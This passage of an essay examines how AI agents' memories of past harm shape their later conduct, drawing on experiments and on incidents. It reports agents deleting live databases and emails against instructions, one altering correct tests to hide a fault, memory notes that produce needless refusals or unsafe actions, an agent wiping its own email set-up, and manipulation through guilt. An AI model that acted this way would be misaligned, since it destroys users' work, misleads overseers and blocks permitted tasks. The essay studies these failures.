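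Mopgar compared the full design with the same model given a plain narrative of the four losses. Reported dread was higher in the plain version with both Priya (1.00 against 0.75) and Jamie (1.40 against 1.20), and the gap between the two callers was almost the same, at 0.40 in the plain version and 0.45 in the full design. The full design also produced ten phrases in which the agent separated a caller from its own past, while the plain version produced none. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because the full design's prompt includes an instruction to say what the agent carries and whether this belongs to the caller.

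In another run, the agent that had talked to Elena and Mark told its story to a second agent, which then spoke to Sam, a nurse who felt unable to drive home after losing a patient. The second agent's private notes mentioned the first agent's memories in every turn. A third agent, which had never heard the story, also spoke to Sam and focused on Sam's own words. Sam felt able to drive home after both conversations, but the outcome could hardly have differed because Sam's lines came from the same script. Passing on the regret changed what the second agent dwelt on, but there is no evidence that it helped Sam.

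### A guilt variable that fades

There is better evidence for simulated guilt that wears off. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) put four copies of a language model into a 13-turn survival game. Each agent uses one unit of power per turn and shuts down if it runs out. It can draw on a shared battery or take 10 units from a forbidden grid. The prompt warns every agent that the grid supplies hospitals and homes, and that taking power from it does direct harm to people.

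When an agent taps the grid, a variable representing guilt rises to its maximum of 10, then falls by 1 each turn. For about three turns, while the variable is above a threshold, the software adds two sentences to what the agent reads, saying that it feels strong guilt and has an impulse to put its mistake right. The agent can still take any action, whereas Arkin's ethical adaptor took away a robot's weapons. A second variable, for satisfaction, rises when agents share power or gather at a discussion table.

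Mohammadi and Yavari tested the system on Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B, two older models that had used the grid heavily. They ran each condition ten times. The table shows how many times per game, on average, the four agents together tapped the grid when power was scarce and when it was plentiful.

| Condition | Gemini, scarce | Gemini, plentiful | Qwen, scarce | Qwen, plentiful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
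| No simulated feelings | 36.0 | 24.7 | 31.3 | 19.7 |
| Feelings described in the prompt | 8.5 | 2.7 | 20.8 | 1.8 |
| Satisfaction only | 33.1 | 21.7 | 20.3 | 4.3 |
| Guilt only | 8.8 | 6.8 | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| Guilt and satisfaction | 8.2 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Both, plus memories of guilt | 5.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.9 |

The prompt told all these agents from the start whom the grid served, and most of them ignored it. They resemble the Iowa patients who knew which decks were bad and drew from them anyway. A reminder of guilt then eliminated most of the offences. At least 95% of the agents still lasted to the end of the game in every condition with guilt, so it didn't make them too timid to survive. This is probably the best evidence from language-model agents that something like regret can improve behaviour when a rule has failed to.

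However, the guilt appears only after the first offence. When power was scarce, each agent began with 10 units and needed 12.5 to survive, so a single tap gave it more than enough. Without simulated feelings, Gemini's agents tapped about nine times each. Qwen's agents with guilt and memory averaged almost exactly one tap each, as we would expect if every agent harmed people once, secured its survival and stopped. Guilt seems to have prevented mostly needless repeat offences, while a lock on the grid would have prevented the first one too.

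Some models had little need for simulated guilt. Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 0.1 taps per game under scarcity with no simulated feelings, though only 45% of its agents survived. All of them could have survived if each had drawn 2.5 units from the shared battery.

Simply describing the feelings in the prompt also did well in several cases. In this condition, agents were told from the start that they would feel guilty after tapping the grid and satisfied after sharing power at the discussion table. Without memory, the guilt and satisfaction variables did clearly better than this description in only one of the six combinations of model and power supply, Qwen under scarcity. When the software also stored memories of guilt, the average was lower than with the description in five of the six.

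The agent's memories of tapping the grid stayed with it after the guilt had worn off. Each recorded the turn, the level of the agent's guilt variable, and its impulse to put things right. This is some support for a lasting trace over one that fades after three turns. But these memories mixed facts with regret, and Mohammadi and Yavari didn't test a memory that only stated the facts, such as "On turn 4, I took power from a hospital," which might have worked just as well.

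Some of the agents that had read about guilt in advance treated it as something they could accept in exchange for what they wanted. A Gemini agent planned to tap the grid "despite the guilt it will cause" and then relieve the guilt by giving power to another agent. Mohammadi and Yavari call this transactional morality. They think their variable avoids it because the agent learns of the guilt only after acting. But an agent that remembers the guilt appearing and fading could plan around it next time.

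The agents also planned to make amends to the wrong party. The grid's victims were people in hospitals and homes, but the game had no action for returning power to them, so the agents, including those with the guilt variable, shared it with one another. One of the agents with the guilt variable planned to make up for the harm by transferring power to its fellow agents, which would not help a patient whose ventilator had stopped. An agent with an impulse to "rectify" harm also needs a way to help the person it harmed.

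### When a record of failure invites a repeat

Agent software already keeps one kind of trace of failure. When an agent makes a faulty tool call (an instruction to another program, such as one that writes a file), the software usually adds the call and the resulting error message to the model's context. Developers assume the model will then avoid the same mistake.

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) found that six small models, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, were more likely to choose a call after seeing it fail. Gumaan gave each model four possible calls, one of which was about to fail. The average probability of choosing the failing call rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after the model had seen it fail.

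To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that said nothing about whether the call had worked. This splits the change in the logarithm of the call's probability into two parts:

change after a recorded failure = effect of seeing the call + effect of learning that it failed

In the smallest model, the total was 23.9. Seeing the call contributed 21.7, and learning that it had failed contributed the other 2.2, also in the wrong direction. Across the experiments, the presence of the call's text alone accounted for 83% of the effect. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, and these models copied the call more readily than they responded to the error message. More detailed error messages made no measurable difference, but a second and third failure of the same call strengthened the effect.

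Gumaan then let one model with half a billion parameters work through 24 office tasks, varying what it saw after a failure.

| What the agent saw after a failed call | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| A short description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
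| Nothing, because the software deleted the attempt | 80% | 33% |
| The call and the error message, with exact repeats blocked | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the attempt led to by far the most repetition. It restored the context in which the model had made the bad call. This model always picked its most likely output, so it usually made the same call again. A model that picks with some randomness might do better on a second try. The database agent would have the same problem if it kept no trace of archive_07.

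With a short description, the model still had a record of the failure but no call to copy. In a separate test, even a bare note that the first attempt had failed made copying much less likely. An agent's record of a harm should therefore describe what happened rather than reproduce the exact command, at least if the agent runs on a small model.

But fewer repeats didn't lead to more solved tasks. Of 24 tasks, the agent solved ten with the ordinary record, eight with the description and fourteen with the instruction not to repeat. With so few tasks, the first two results are hard to tell apart. The gain from the instruction was statistically significant, but the instruction didn't clearly reduce repetition, and Gumaan offers no firm explanation for the gain.

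Blocking exact repeats also had a weakness, since the agent could still make a slightly different version of the same call. In one task, it kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message to it. If a company blocks one deletion command and its agent doesn't know why, the agent could similarly try a variation of that command.

None of these failed calls hurt anybody. The larger models in each family copied less, but Gumaan did not test models large enough to show whether the effect disappears at the size of today's leading systems.

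Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested much larger models in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and found a related problem. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the history held, the more often the model added incorrectly at the hundredth turn. They scored only the latest addition, so an old mistake in the total couldn't itself make the new answer wrong.

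Larger models handled a long history better, but not a history full of errors. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect after a hundred correct turns, got worse when their past answers were wrong. Asking models to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem, but removing the old turns helped. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that other researchers have found that models that go wrong in a conversation do not recover.

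Models that reason before answering didn't show this effect. Versions of Qwen3 with this ability were just as accurate at the hundredth turn when all their earlier answers had been wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models didn't refer back to their earlier answers as they reasoned. So they were ignoring their errors more than learning from them, which works for addition but wouldn't stop an agent from deleting a second archive. The planted errors also weren't labeled as errors, unlike those in a record that clearly describes what went wrong.

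### Lessons that spread too far

Agents built on the strongest models can misuse memory in a different way, by writing a sensible lesson and then applying it where it doesn't belong. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in six frontier models.

In one experiment, a user told the agent about a setback, such as a failed exam, caused by feedback that had let errors through. The user complained of having been reassured instead of corrected. The agent then wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, the software loaded the note and asked the agent to assess other work.

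With these notes, Claude Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1% without them. The rate reached 65% for Sonnet 5, 54% for Fable 5 and 46% for Opus 4.8, none of which had exceeded 4% without the notes. All five Claude models in the experiment also marked down fully correct mathematical proofs. When Opus 4.7 compared the user's poem with a worse one, it preferred the user's poem 24% of the time, down from 55%.

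An over-cautious agent that reviews work would behave much like this. Suppose a student submits 100 arguments, half of them flawed, and the agent now catches every flaw but also rejects 30 of the 50 sound arguments. Almost four in ten of its objections are then wrong, and a student who trusts it will spend hours repairing sound arguments. However, the agent in this experiment had only heard about a harm, and might react differently to one it had caused.

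Other notes made agents less careful. Users doing minor coding chores told the agent to stop asking for confirmation. In later high-stakes simulations, such as changing where a company sends its payments, notes from those chores raised the rate of unsafe actions from below 1% to between 66% and 81% for Sonnet 4.6, and to between 35% and 58% for Opus 4.7. Notes can therefore make agents too bold or too timid, depending on what the notes exaggerate.

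Liang and colleagues describe overgeneralisation in terms of scope. An agent overgeneralises in writing a note if the note's stated scope includes situations in which the agent's history does not justify the lesson. It can also overgeneralise in reading, by applying a note outside that stated scope.

The loss of archive_07 justifies extra checks before deleting a table that might hold live data. If the agent writes "always get approval before deleting anything", it has dropped the condition about live data and will ask a manager about its own temporary files. If it records the condition correctly but still asks about those files, it is misreading the note. If 100 of its next 1,000 jobs involve tables like archive_07, a note that keeps the condition affects only those 100, while the broader note also affects every deletion in the other 900.

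Liang and colleagues had a model compare 599 of the permission notes with the original instructions, and it rated 93% of the notes as broader. The ratings didn't consistently predict how often agents acted unsafely, so reading the notes wasn't a reliable way to find the dangerous ones. To find out whether a lesson has made its agent over-cautious, a company would have to give the agent harmless requests and count the refusals.

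Raw transcripts usually did less harm than the agents' own notes. In the tests of unsafe actions, agents with notes generally acted unsafely 1.1 to 4.3 times as often as agents with transcripts of the same sessions. The difference was greater in an experiment where agents had rightly updated some outdated software tests and later encountered correct tests that had caught a real fault. Sonnet 5 altered the correct tests to hide the fault in 82% of cases with its own notes, 1% with transcripts and 3% with no memory. But in some tasks that involved working through a batch of decisions, transcripts did as much harm as notes.

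This casts some doubt on the view in *From Storage to Experience* that general rules are safer to keep than whole episodes. A record of an episode at least preserves the circumstances of the harm. An agent could store a lesson with the conditions under which it applies and a link to the record, so that a person, or the agent in a later session, can check which situations the lesson was meant to cover.

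Liang and colleagues tested mostly Claude models on fairly short tasks and loaded the memory automatically. An agent that has to search for its notes might miss some harmful ones as well as some useful ones.

### The wording of a hazard

How a note describes a danger may also affect how often an agent refuses. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, described the same restriction on a document involved in a lawsuit either with an explicit warning or with only the facts of the case. Across seven tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro always held back from using the document when it saw the warning and never did when it saw the facts. GPT-5.4 held back 95% of the time with the warning and 48% with the facts, while Gemini 3 Flash did so 43% and 14% of the time.

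Only the DeepSeek result was statistically significant. With seven tasks, a difference can reach significance only if at least six tasks change in the same direction and none changes in the other. The effect did not replicate consistently when Xiao repeated the comparison on seven publishing tasks. The warning made no difference to DeepSeek's rate, raised GPT-5.4's by 43 percentage points and lowered Gemini's by 14. None of these results was significant.

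The warning also included an explicit instruction about what not to do, which an agent that read the facts had to work out for itself. Some of the difference may therefore come from clearer instructions rather than alarming language. Holding back was the right choice in all these tasks, so where the warning raised refusals, it improved the agents' decisions. In a permanent memory file, the same wording could lead an agent to refuse safe deletions, because it would read the warning before hundreds of them. A note such as "A table labelled as test data held live records on 3 March; restore the backup before deleting" gives the database agent both the fact and the instruction without alarming language.

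## Deployed agents after mistakes, and what developers ask of them

Experimenters know what an agent remembers because they chose what to put in its memory. When a deployed agent wipes a real database, public reports usually cover what it destroyed and how it apologised. Few mention what the agent stored in memory, and fewer still follow its later work.

### Apologies after deletions

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of a user, Jason Lemkin, during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. When questioned, it called this a "catastrophic failure on my part", as Nolan reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (2025). It also wrote "I violated your explicit trust and instructions", according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. The agent then told Lemkin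 that he could not roll the database back and the data was gone for good. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered his data, as the technology blogger Vanlightly recounts.

An agent can apologize fluently and give bad advice in the same episode. If Lemkin had believed the advice, he would have given up data he could still recover. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible", which treats the deletion as a fault in the product. A company that acts on that view changes the agent's permissions, which works even if the agent remembers nothing.

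In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. It also deleted the backups stored with the database. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent, when asked to explain itself, produced a "written confession" listing the safety rules it had broken. The company has since recovered the data, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The confession shows that the model could match its action to the rules afterwards, but not whether it would do so before another deletion, and nobody has published what it did next.

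One apology was more useful because it came early and unprompted. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes a developer who connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. The agent ran a command that compares versions of a database's structure and needs a scratch database to work in. It gave the command the live database instead, and the tool wiped all 22 tables. Within minutes the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, then told the developer that the database was destroyed and accepted the blame. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources.

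This closely resembles the loss of archive_07, where the agent also mistook live data for something disposable. But the customer there didn't find out for four weeks. Prompt disclosure gives the victim a record while it can still help, and doesn't require the agent to carry anything into its next session. Antipov blames the loss mainly on the access the developer had granted, and recommends separate test databases, read-only access by default and human confirmation before destructive commands.

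In November 2026, a Claude agent assigned to renumber pages deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor in Chicago. It told him that he was right to be angry and that it had been careless, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox. Here too, there is nothing on record about the agent after its apology.

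### A rule saved after the harm

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had an agent that reported storing a lesson after a mistake. In February 2026 she connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting hundreds of emails. Messages reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison show that it continued while she typed "STOP OPENCLAW". She had to run to her computer to shut it down.

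Yue then asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction. "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," it answered, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. It added that it had written a hard rule into its memory to show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute.

Yue's own explanation is different. Her inbox was so large that the software had to compact the conversation, shortening the earlier text to make room, and the instruction was lost. If she is right, the agent no longer had the instruction when it broke the rule. Her question repeated the rule, so the model only had to agree with her.

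The saved rule could still be an improvement, because a memory file is stored outside the conversation and survives compaction. But the rule would have to reach the model's context in the next session, and there is no public account of whether it did. It is also so broad that an agent following it strictly would present a plan before archiving even one newsletter.

### Self-condemnation within a session

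Regretful text can affect an agent's actions even if nothing is saved after the session. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* describes a screenshot from June 2025 in which Google's Gemini wrote that it had made so many mistakes that it could "no longer be trusted". It then deleted all the code files it had created. That August, PC Gamer reported another case in which Gemini, after repeatedly failing to fix a bug, called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family and all possible and impossible universes, and then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

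Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called this an "annoying infinite looping bug". Google DeepMind told reporters that it was working on a permanent fix and had already made some updates, according to Windows Central. Kilpatrick's explanation is plausible, because Gumaan found that small models tend to copy text already in their context, and a page of self-reproach is an easy pattern to continue.

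But the files were gone whatever the cause, and a program with one fault is usually more useful than no program. If a designer puts passages about guilt into an agent's memory, it is worth testing whether the agent deletes its own work, since that is a natural way to continue a text about being unfit to do it.

### Guilt as a way to manipulate an agent

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes two weeks in February 2026 when twenty researchers tried to break a group of OpenClaw agents. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat server and lasting memory, so the paper gives a much fuller view of what happens after a mistake.

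OpenClaw stores an agent's memory in text files, including a long-term memory file and a daily log of events. Other files describe the agent's persona and instructions, and the software inserts these into the model's context on every turn. The agent can search its memories. Before compacting a long conversation, the software prompts the agent to save anything important. If Yue's agent was prompted this way, it evidently didn't save her instruction. Agents are supposed only to add to the daily log, but they can edit all these files, so one that has harmed somebody can change its record of the harm.

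One agent, Ash, published an account of its work that named six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained. Ash apologised and offered to remove the name, which would have been a proportionate remedy. Alex rejected this offer and then each further concession as too little. Ash deleted the researchers' names, email addresses and research descriptions from its memory files. It offered to delete its whole long-term memory, then withdrew the offer. Finally it agreed to leave the server, though only an administrator could remove it, and said more than a dozen times that it was done responding to anyone.

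After more than an hour, Ash's owner stepped in and told it that this was its server. "Understood. I'll stay," it replied.

Ash had done something wrong, and Alex used that to get far more from it than the mistake justified. Shapira and colleagues trace the weakness to training that makes models responsive to people in distress. An agent that carried regret might be even easier to exploit. Suppose the database agent's memory held a passage about the customer whose records it destroyed. Anyone claiming to speak for that customer could tell the agent that nothing it had offered was enough, and ask for another customer's files. A short list of permitted amends would limit the damage. The agent could restore what it can, explain what happened, and pass every other demand to a named engineer, much as Schiavi wants a human to answer for the agent.

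The deletion was also a poor remedy. Ash told Alex that the record was gone, but the names were still in the current session's context, and a second researcher soon noticed that it still knew Alex. After that session ended, Ash would have had no note that Alex objects to being named and could easily have named Alex again. A note such as "Ask people before naming them in public posts" would have kept the lesson without the personal details.

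Another incident from the study shows how a trace can fail even when nobody deletes it. Ash promised a researcher to keep a secret, then wiped its own email set-up to get rid of a message that contained it. The message was still on the email provider's server, where the owner saw it. Ash nevertheless wrote in a public post that "Nuclear options work". A later session that took this as a lesson would repeat a method that destroyed the owner's email installation without deleting the message.

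In the other incident, Ash recognised an impostor who had taken its owner's display name. The impostor then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no access to the conversation in which it had detected the impostor, and persuaded Ash to delete its memory files.

### An agent that kept working

MJ Rathbun, the OpenClaw agent that published an attack on the Matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh, also apologised. A second post the next day said the agent had "crossed a line", and the attack disappeared from its site. According to the blog Unreplug, nobody could tell whether the agent or a person had written the apology.

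The agent went on submitting code to open-source projects, Shambaugh writes in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. In a later comment, it said its operator had told it after the incident to work things out with maintainers and not waste effort arguing. But in the same comment, it said it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance. Shambaugh finds the comment confused and doesn't put much weight on it.

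The operator then came forward anonymously. According to The Decoder, he said he gave the agent very little day-to-day guidance and switched it between models from several companies. The agent's configuration included the line "Don't stand down". In a passage quoted on the forum Hacker News, he says he can't tell which model introduced or changed some of the configuration's lines. If the agent did treat maintainers better afterwards, the cause could have been a lesson in its memory, a message from the operator, an edited file or simply a different model.

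### Notes that harden into false beliefs

The longest public record comes from the AI Village, an experiment in which agents from several companies have their own computers, share a chat and pursue broad goals for months. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by two outside observers, Kozobarich and Horwitz, describes how one agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, interpreted its own misclicks as platform faults. It named the faults, kept them in its notes, and led the other agents through a week of debugging that documented 26 of them.

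The project's director eventually explained that most of the problems were user error. Gemini 2.5 stored the correction but called it "The Great Misinterpretation", an event that had invalidated its "entire operational framework". A related model, Gemini 3 Pro, first asked for a human to try to reproduce the faults. When this failed, it recorded that it had disproved them through its own testing and didn't mention the director. Its memory was then right about the faults but had lost the useful fact that the director had been right when the agents were wrong.

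Kozobarich and Horwitz also saw other agents stop attempting tasks because they had come to believe the environment was broken. This looks like the hot stove effect spreading through a group. Kozobarich and Horwitz call their essay "far from a rigorous or scientific document" and chose to write about the most dramatic models.

Later, Gemini 2.5 came to believe that a hostile intelligence was working against it through the system. The project's staff asked the other agents to help. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* recounts how those agents talked it out of the belief in nine minutes. The correction was in its memory at the end of that day and a week later. Gemini resumed work on its assigned goals but was no better at them, and it now blamed bugs instead of an adversary.

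Of these cases, this one has the best evidence that changing an agent's stored notes changed its conduct. Correcting a false belief ended the avoidance but didn't make the agent click more accurately. That would have required a lesson about clicking or a better model.

By November 2026, the same agent's memory contained something like the life story that Mopgar designs on purpose. AI Digest, which runs the Village, includes the text in its profile *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. The agent calls its history "a story of transformation forged in public failure" and recounts four consecutive failed attempts to change a shared codebase, after which project leaders made it work with a reviewer.

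Its conduct on that project did not obviously improve. According to the profile's summary, which another AI model wrote and which may contain errors, it merged changes nobody had assigned to it and approved one after checking three of twelve items. Another agent repeatedly told it to stop. Each time it promised "disciplined, silent inaction", then announced it had received a go-ahead meant for somebody else. Its five most recent listed sessions, all from a single hour on 21 November, are titled "Proactive MR review" (an MR is a request to merge code).

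The memory also has a section on command structure, so the agent may well have stored both the rule and the story, but neither seems to have been enough. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, and it might have done worse without the story.

### What developers specify

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values the company wants its models to have. It asks Claude to care about the consequences of its actions, take ownership of its mistakes and try to learn from them, as a mature adult would, but without excessive anxiety, self-flagellation or perfectionism. This approach is closer to Bittner than to Mopgar, whose design forbids drawing lessons.

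The passage describes an attitude, not a way to store information, so a developer who builds on Claude decides much of what it can learn from one session to the next. The developer could also defeat the passage's aim, for instance by including in every prompt a story that reproaches Claude for its mistakes.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, focused on the mistake itself, mainly on preventing harm and keeping people informed. OpenAI asked models to avoid errors of fact and reasoning and, when acting for someone, to limit side effects and tell the person about them.

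Stating an aim doesn't show that a model meets it. The Claude agents that told Baude and the website's developer what they had done took ownership, at least in words, but neither case shows whether they learned anything. There is also some sign of the over-caution that Anthropic wants to avoid. A commentary by hugobowne, also called *Claude's Constitution*, quotes Claude Mythos Preview as reporting "an internal pull toward hedging and refusal as a default" and agreeing that this is often a failure. But a model's description of its own tendencies is weak evidence, and a count of its needless refusals would be far better.

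### Why incidents can't settle the question

None of these cases has a comparison agent. To find out how Gemini's story of public failure affected its behavior, someone would have to run a copy of the agent on the same project without the story, as researchers do in controlled memory experiments. Operators also tend to change several things at once after a harm. They write a rule, remove a permission, switch to a newer model and watch more closely, and any of these could explain a month without another harm.

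An agent that goes a month without repeating a mistake may have been lucky rather than learned from it. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of thousands of test runs. An agent with that failure rate that learns nothing from a mistake still has a 34% chance of completing its next five runs without another, and about a 4% chance of completing fifteen. A clean record is much weaker evidence of learning when the harm is rare. If one deletion in 10,000 destroys live data, an agent that has learned nothing has a 90% chance of completing its next 1,000 deletions safely.

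The cases also reach the public because they are striking. Journalists have nothing to write about when an agent loses a file, notes the cause and works normally for a year, or when one quietly starts refusing safe requests. Incident collections have the same bias. The AI Incident Database's entry on MJ Rathbun, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), reproduces Shambaugh's own blog post, so it adds no independent account. Shapira and colleagues state that they aimed to show that certain failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do.

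Even the recorded cause of an incident can be wrong. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) classifies Yue's case as an agent ignoring a safety rule, but Yue thinks the rule was no longer in the agent's context. The remedy depends on which account is right, since a stronger warning won't help if it isn't in the agent's context.

An agent's own explanation isn't enough to decide between them. OpenClaw's "I remember" and MJ Rathbun's claim to have deployed itself are both doubtful, and the reasoning some agents display may be no more reliable. Gemini's displayed reasoning suddenly became breezy while its chat messages stayed gloomy, which led Kozobarich and Horwitz to suspect that a separate, smaller model rewrites the reasoning before anyone sees it.

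### What operators could log

Operators could make incidents much more informative by keeping a few facts that they now tend to lose. The first is the exact text that went into memory after the harm, with every later version and whoever wrote it. MJ Rathbun's operator would then have known where "Don't stand down" came from. The second is whether each later session loaded that text. The third is every later decision of the same kind, including refusals, requests for approval and uneventful successes, together with the model and permissions in force. For the database agent, one line might look like this:

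At 02:10 on 9 April, an agent was asked to delete the table tmp_88. It loaded version 3 of memory entry 12, which the agent had written and an engineer had shortened. The model and its permissions were the same as in March. The backup check passed, but the agent refused to delete the table. The table was left in place and marked to see whether anybody would open it.

The operator could tell from a few hundred such lines whether the agent had become more careful or just more reluctant. They could also replay some of the requests on a copy of the system with entry 12 removed from its memory and see whether the copy still refuses.

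These logs would have to be stored where the agent can't edit them, given what Ash did to its own logs. They would also contain customers' data, so operators would probably share only counts. Those counts would still be useful if they included the refusals.

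## How far the clinical findings apply to AI agents

Until operators keep logs like these, hospitals have the best record of what happens to those who keep working after causing harm. But a clinical finding is a reason to expect a similar problem in an agent only if the agent shares the cause of the problem in people. The table compares the causes, and its last column covers only evidence from agents.

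| Problem in clinicians | Cause in people | Counterpart in agents | Evidence in agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion | A body that needs rest and doesn't get enough | None between sessions, though a long session full of failures can go badly | Good for decline within a session, none for tiredness |
| Build-up of residue | Distress that hasn't faded when the next case begins | Entries that the agent adds and nobody retires | Files do grow, but there is little sign that their effect grows too |
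| Avoidance | Dread of reminders, and no new experience to correct it | Refused tasks that produce no new results | Strong in mathematical models, anecdotal in deployed agents |
| Over-reaction to one case | A dramatic case is easier to recall than uneventful ones | A file that lists losses but not successes, or a lesson written too broadly | Good for broad lessons, though not about harm the agent caused |
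| Shame ("I am harmful") | A lasting view of oneself | A self-description that the software loads every session | Weak |
| Numbness | Repeated distress that one can't act on | Exceptions that the agent saves as standing rules | Good, but the cause is different |

### Exhaustion and strain

An agent has no body to tire, so a session that follows a night of heavy work starts in the same state as any other, provided it loads the same files. If there is too much work, the company can start another copy of the agent, an option that a short-staffed hospital ward doesn't have with nurses.

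Some models produce text that looks like strain within a session. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models various tasks and kept rejecting their answers. Another model scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. The average for Google's Gemma 27B rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and more than 70% of its eight-turn conversations scored 5 or higher. For models outside the Gemma and Gemini families, fewer than 1% of conversations scored that high.

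The distress that AI models express seems to come from training rather than effort. Before developers trained them to act as assistants, models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families expressed similar amounts of distress. Assistant training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma on just 280 pairs of answers to number puzzles, with one frustrated and one calm answer in each pair. The share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3%, with no loss on tests of mathematics and reasoning, whereas hospitals have no comparable treatment for burnout.

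### Build-up, avoidance and over-reaction

Traces of harm accumulate whenever an agent keeps adding to a file that nobody prunes. A nurse's moral residue may level off, but a file that retains every entry keeps growing until the software stops loading all of it.

Takase's *The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026) describes how agents' notes piled up at a small Japanese calligraphy business that runs about a dozen AI roles. Nine of them loaded between 9 and 122 kilobytes of notes at the start of every session. The business cut one role's notes to 2 kilobytes, then found that another of that role's files had grown to 66 kilobytes and mentioned 144 past sessions. Takase thinks the agents imitate what they read, so a long diary leads to another long entry. These figures measure how much the agents read, not how much it affected them. In Mopgar's run, the only one that tracked an agent's reported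 dread through several losses, the dread rose once and then levelled off.

Deleting an entry may not remove its effects. Suppose the database agent reacts to the loss of archive_07 by writing "never delete large tables", and an engineer removes the rule a month later. The agent's records now cover a month in which it deleted no large tables, so it may conclude that this is company practice and write the rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They found links between agents' earlier and later rules that are consistent with it, though the links don't prove that one rule produced the next.

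Wang and colleagues also tested a memory that keeps records of past attempts and their outcomes but no rules. For each new task, the agent either uses the records directly or works out guidance from them and discards it afterwards. Across three models and three sets of simulated tasks, agents with this memory succeeded about 60% of the time on average, compared with 49% for agents that stored their rules. The tasks were household chores, shopping and science exercises, so mistakes led to failed tasks but didn't hurt anyone. The result still suggests that rules nobody reconsiders can do more damage than records.

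The clinical findings on avoidance apply to AI agents even if the agents feel no dread. An agent that avoids a task after causing harm gets no new evidence about it, so it can't find out if it has overestimated the risk. This is known as the hot stove effect. An agent with no memory can't get stuck this way, but it can't learn from the harm either.

AI agents can also over-react. Doctors prescribed less warfarin after one patient bled, and the database agent could likewise become too cautious if its file recorded archive_07 but not the forty clean-ups that went well. A lesson written too broadly can have the same effect, as in the experiments by Liang and colleagues.

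Clinicians often keep replaying an error they already understand, and an error can also keep influencing a model that has identified it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) describes tests in which models saw a wrong draft before trying to combine four numbers to make 24. Even when GPT-OSS-20B had correctly judged the draft to be wrong, it did much worse than it did without a draft. Nvidia's Nemotron models partly recovered, and some did better than they had without a draft. Labelling an old mistake as a mistake may therefore be enough for some agents but not for others.

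### Shame and numbness

A person's shame can last for years because their view of themselves persists. An agent gets its view of itself from its training or its context, so a passage such as "I am an agent that destroys what people give me" could have a similar effect as long as the software keeps loading it into that context.

Over some twenty sessions, the status file for one role at the calligraphy business turned into a log of corrections to the role, which the agent read before doing anything else. The person in charge found the role hesitant and defensive, and coaching didn't help. Takase blames the file and argues that shortening it would still have left a list of failures. That is plausible, but nobody ran the same role without the log, and the role might have needed frequent correction because its work was harder.

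*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Imas) tests the effect of stored wording more directly. Half the agents had adequate work rejected five or six times without a useful explanation. Afterwards they questioned the legitimacy of the system they worked in slightly more, by about 2 to 5% of a seven-point scale. In a follow-up of 320 sessions, agents wrote notes for future copies of themselves. In one note, Gemini 3 Pro advised its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice". New agents then read the notes and did light work, and those with notes from overworked agents shifted in the same direction.

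Imas calls the follow-up preliminary. It measured agents' survey answers, not their behavior, and the notes described tedious work rather than harm to anyone. The follow-up does show that an account of an experience can affect an agent that never had it.

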